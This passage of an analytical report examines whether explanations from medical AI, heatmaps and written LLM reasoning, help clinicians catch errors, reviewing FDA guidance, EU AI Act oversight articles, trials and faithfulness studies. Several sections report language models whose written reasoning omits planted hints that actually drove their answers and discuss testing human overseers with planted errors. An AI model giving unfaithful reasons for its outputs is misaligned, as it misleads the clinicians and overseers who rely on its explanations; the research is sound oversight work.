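For software that can still qualify, the agency recommends providing four kinds of information: the purpose and intended users, the inputs, a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails to qualify partly because the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. A list of influential measurements might provide that information, but the agency does not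 prescribe any particular method.

The FDA issued this version on 29 January 2026, a few weeks after a first revision of its 2022 guidance. Faruq and Deoras explain that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth. The agency also says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

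The guidance is not binding and covers only which software counts as a device. Other rules set the requirements for devices, so the guidance does not require the maker of an ECG model to explain anything. For software outside the device rules, the agency says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation. Professionals could pass such a test by finding and understanding the information, without showing that it helps them reject a wrong recommendation.

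### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider", and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is its "deployer".

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text of the law as amended to July 2026, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output".

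Those two words weaken the requirement considerably. A provider whose model produces heatmaps has to describe them, but the article does not clearly oblige anyone to produce heatmaps. It also does not mention faithfulness, and a provider could accurately describe a display that misrepresents the model.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers have to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

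- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. The article has a stricter rule for the remote identification of people from biometric data such as faces, where at least two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second reader for medical diagnoses, although an independent second reader produced good results in Cabitza and colleagues' comparison.

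The AI Act requires providers to enable users to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in the provider's manual, for example, does not change how many alerts a night nurse has to handle, because the hospital decides that.

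Neither article applies to medical devices yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027. Under the original law, all rules would have been in force by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight bodies. It also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

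The articles, as now written, may never apply to ECG readers. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying medical device law and changing the list that connects it to the AI Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Parliament's public health committee has since backed revisions that largely keep the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Germany's association of TÜV inspection companies warned in September 2026 that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members are paid to test products, so they have expertise but also a commercial interest in the outcome.

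### What the rules assume and what the trials measured

Both sets of rules rely on a clinician who can examine an output, judge it and reject it when it is wrong. The hospital studies contain little evidence about any of these steps.

| What the rules rely on | Closest measurement in the hospital studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians review the basis of a recommendation | Whether they ordered the suggested scan (EAGLE) |
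| Clinicians interpret the output correctly | Whether staff identified seizures that were on the EEG (ANSeR) |
| Clinicians override wrong outputs | How many flagged patients had no scan, without a check on who needed one (EAGLE) |
| Clinicians remain aware of automation bias | None |

The FDA's view that urgency prevents careful review is plausible and matches what clinicians said in interviews about emergencies. The law also implies that a professional with enough time and information will rely on her own judgement, but the evidence for this is weaker. The sleep technicians in Hwang and colleagues' experiment were not treating an emergency, yet explanations did not help them catch more of the AI's errors.

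Explanations also do little to stop clinicians from failing to act when the model gives no alert. The ANSeR trial could detect such failures because the researchers knew which recordings contained seizures. Staff with the algorithm identified a slightly smaller share of the affected newborns than staff without it, though the difference may well be due to chance. A trial that checked only the model's alerts would not have found this difference.

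A trial like EAGLE could test an explanation directly by giving every team the model's results and a random half of the teams a heatmap as well. About 6% of EAGLE's patients had a positive result, and half of those in the AI group had a scan. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, each group would need about 26,000 patients, of whom about 1,560 would have a positive result. It would need even more because the researchers would be randomising teams rather than individual patients. EAGLE had fewer than 12,000 patients in each group. The trial would show only whether heatmaps made clinicians follow the model's advice more often. To learn whether heatmaps helped clinicians judge which advice to follow, the researchers would also have to scan a random sample of the positive patients whose clinicians had declined to order a scan.

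## What this implies for overseeing more capable systems

Human oversight usually depends on a person who could work out the answer herself, given enough time. Some ECG models already produce outputs that no doctor can check this way, and more capable systems will probably do the same in many other fields. An explanation is then one of the few things an overseer can use to judge the output.

### An age that doctors cannot see

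Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, trained a network to estimate a patient's age from an ECG. In a test group of 218,169 Brazilian patients, its estimates were off by 8.4 years on average, and the errors predicted mortality. Patients whose estimated age was more than eight years above their real age died at 1.79 times the rate of patients whose two ages were close, after adjustment for age and sex. Patients whose estimated age was more than eight years below their real age died at 0.78 times the rate of the same comparison group. The pattern also appeared in patients whose ECGs were normal by ordinary standards.

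Three experienced doctors then looked at 134 pairs of normal ECGs and had to pick the one in each pair with the higher ECG-age, the age the network estimated from the ECG. The two patients in each pair had the same age and sex, but the network had usually overestimated one patient's age and underestimated the other's, each by more than eight years. The doctors' majority verdict was right for about 57% of the pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing.

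Feedback did not improve the doctors' scores, which were 64.4% in the first round, 62.2% in the second, when the researchers told them the answers, and 45.5% in the third. Each round had only about 45 pairs, so the fall may be due to chance, and longer training might have worked.

In a separate exercise, the same doctors reviewed heatmaps for 50 pairs of normal ECGs. Working independently, they noticed that the maps gave unusual weight to the slower parts of the signal, such as the P and T waves. The maps suggest where the network's estimate was most sensitive, but they don't show what makes a T wave look old or whether the estimate for any one patient was sound. The evidence that ECG-age is meaningful came from following patients and counting deaths, which required neither an explanation nor a doctor who could see the pattern.

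### Reasons in words

Large language models can go beyond marking a location by naming findings, citing guidelines and setting out steps, each of which a reader can in principle check.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and returns an answer with cited passages. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, marked whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations.

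The table uses the two reliance ratios from earlier, RAIR for switching to correct advice and RSR for keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians switched to that answer 77% of the time if it was right, and gave up their own right answer 65% of the time if CORA was wrong. Even after reading and rating the evidence, they could barely tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones.

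There was some reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the others. But a passage about the right disease can look supportive without containing the fact that determines the answer.

The RSR of 35% comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also did not control which citations looked supportive, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously.

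Written reasoning did better in a randomised experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

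Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give little support to this. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when it gave the diagnosis alone. The rate was much higher only with the ranked list, at 63% to 80%. These rates also depend on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the diagnosis alone.

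That difference in accuracy may explain part of the gain. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not statistically significant when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed many cases where the format could have mattered.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays by testing them on doctors and members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

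| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In the cases where it was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant.

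The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) quotes the lead author as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

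However, these physicians named the right disease in only 11.5% of cases without AI. If they did equally well on the cases that the AI got wrong, its roughly 380 wrong predictions could have led them to change at most about 44 right answers, spread over four displays. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether doctors give up right answers. Medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

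People can also mistake agreement between AI outputs for proof. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 members of the public judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only an AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

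Showing participants the separate verdicts raised their acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but reduced their rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from cars on which the verdicts agreed, and participants made no use of visible disagreement. Their trust in agreement was understandable, since in everyday life agreement is usually some evidence that a judgment is right. But one language model had produced every verdict, and outputs from the same model can easily share a mistake.

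### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Written reasoning can be unfaithful, just as a heatmap can. One way to test it is to add a hint to a question, such as "the correct answer is option B", and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions that the model otherwise gets right:

Acknowledgement rate = (answers that changed to the hinted one, with reasoning that credits the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted one)

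Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. When given a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omits the hint would see a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

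Long reasoning is not a sign of openness either. Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat one as an instruction. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used no planted hints and still found written reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

Researchers can also remove a stated reason and ask the question again. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six language models and 150 medical exam questions. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, a model cited both findings. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.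 In Afolabi and colleagues' version of the test, about 10% of reasoning steps did.

These figures probably exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, a raised ST segment and a blood test might keep the diagnosis without any one of them, even though all three influenced her. For the same reason, removing single ECG leads can make a model's explanation look unfaithful when it isn't.

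Overlapping evidence could also explain why removals changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% and 21.2%). Several findings often support a right answer, while an unstable answer may change whenever the question is repeated. Bolla and colleagues found more changes on questions where a model's answers already varied between repeated runs.

The newest measurements suggest that even a reliable test of faithfulness would not identify wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) measured the faithfulness of the whole reasoning and of its final step, and found that neither was consistently linked to whether the answer was right. The final step tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain. Even if a doctor knew that an explanation gave the model's real reasons, she would still have to judge whether those reasons were good.

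Written reasoning may be more faithful on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, though the paper also cites cases in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. ChatGPT-5 got 92% of Afolabi and colleagues' questions right, so it may not have needed many of the steps it wrote. The tests also don't examine models' internal processing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with that processing.

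### How much approval proves

The CORA results can be used to estimate roughly how much more likely an answer is to be right when a person approves it. In 144 decisions, a citation seemed supportive and either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of them (84%). Assuming that every physician who gave up a right answer took CORA's instead, physicians approved 108 of CORA's answers, of which 93 (86%) were right. CORA's answers were therefore only two percentage points more likely to be right when a physician had approved them.

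Physicians' approval was a better sign that CORA was right when no citation seemed to support its answer. CORA was right in 67% of those disagreements overall, and in 17 of the 19 (89%) where physicians accepted its answer anyway. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that physicians thought harder when the citations gave them no easy reason to agree.

The calculation excludes cases in which the physician had already reached CORA's answer alone. Agreement is stronger evidence in those cases because it comes from two separate readings. Organisations can preserve that evidence by recording a person's own answer before showing the AI's. In Xu and colleagues' study, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was higher when they saw its advice first. The increase was largest, at 19 points, with written explanations.

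This precaution works only if the person's own answer is better than a guess. When doctors judge age from an ECG, their accuracy is close to chance, so their approval would add almost no information beyond the model's past record.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

An organisation that relies on human approval can measure how well its reviewers perform by mixing known errors into the outputs they review. It would also have to count how often they reject correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

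Such a test needs more errors than most of the clinical experiments included. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). To rule out a miss rate above 1%, they would need to catch all of about 300 planted errors.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The dangerous doses on the simulated intensive care ward did not, because they were extreme and came with the same explanations as safe doses. A fair test would use mistakes the system actually made, with the explanations it gave for them. Chanda and colleagues propose varying the answers and the citations separately, by pairing both right and wrong answers with citations that support the answer, citations that only share its topic, citations that contradict it, or no citations.

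Even careful tests that use planted errors have limits. Reviewers may look harder if they know about the test, and in live care someone has to withdraw each planted error before it reaches a patient. More fundamentally, researchers can plant only errors they can recognise themselves. The results may not apply to mistakes too subtle for anyone to identify, which is the kind more capable systems are likely to make.

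### Checks that do not use the explanation

In mathematics, a person or an AI system can avoid this problem by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers do not have to find the proof persuasive, or even follow it, because a proof with a gap would fail the check however persuasive it was. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what they think it means.

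Few medical questions allow anything similar, but some parts of them do. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Software translates the patient's record into formal constraints, and a solver determines whether the patient qualifies. If the stated reason for excluding someone is a blood result, a researcher can change that result and run the solver again. When this test failed, the cause was mainly an error in rewriting or translating the record. The solver's logic was sound, but its results depend on an accurate translation.

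No solver can prove that an artery is blocked. The nearest equivalent to a proof is to look at the artery, or to follow patients to see what happens to them, as Lima and colleagues did. These checks are stronger than an explanation because a convincing but wrong account cannot influence the result. However, they can be slow, expensive or invasive. Follow-up also measures how often a system is right across many patients, so a doctor who has to act quickly cannot use it to determine whether the system is right about a particular patient.

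Explanations can still help people decide what to check. Bolla and colleagues suggest treating explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning. A clinician who does this would have reason to open the guideline when the model cites it, or to repeat the ECG when the model highlights a lead.

### Objections

The clinicians' failures may not predict how well trained overseers would do. Most of the people in these experiments had a few minutes per case and no practice in finding a model's errors, and the physicians who used CORA had no warning that some of its answers would be wrong. People whose whole job is to look for errors might do much better. But the clinicians could often do the task themselves, an advantage that overseers of more capable systems may lack. The physicians who used CORA answered 71% of the questions correctly before they saw its answers.

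Heatmaps' poor record on ECGs may not apply to systems that give reasons for their answers, and Spitzer and colleagues' result gives some grounds for optimism about step-by-step reasoning. However, when the advice was wrong, written explanations misled people more than heatmaps did, both in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study and in Xu and colleagues' study of the public. A written argument gives readers more to check, but it also gives them more reasons to accept a wrong answer. None of these experiments let people question the system or see the case against its answer, which might have made the arguments easier to test.

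Better explanations may also have different effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain was statistically significant, although 20 of the dermatologists became less accurate. Language models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, and *CRoS* describes a training method that makes their reasoning more faithful. Doctors would be justified in trusting good explanations if these accompanied right answers much more reliably than wrong ones.

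Greater capability would reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones easier to catch. People have less reason to check a system that is almost always right, and its rare mistakes might come with explanations as good as those for its correct outputs. A faithful explanation of a wrong output helps only a reader who can recognise the mistake, and for an output like ECG-age, the doctors in Lima and colleagues' study could not see what the model had detected.
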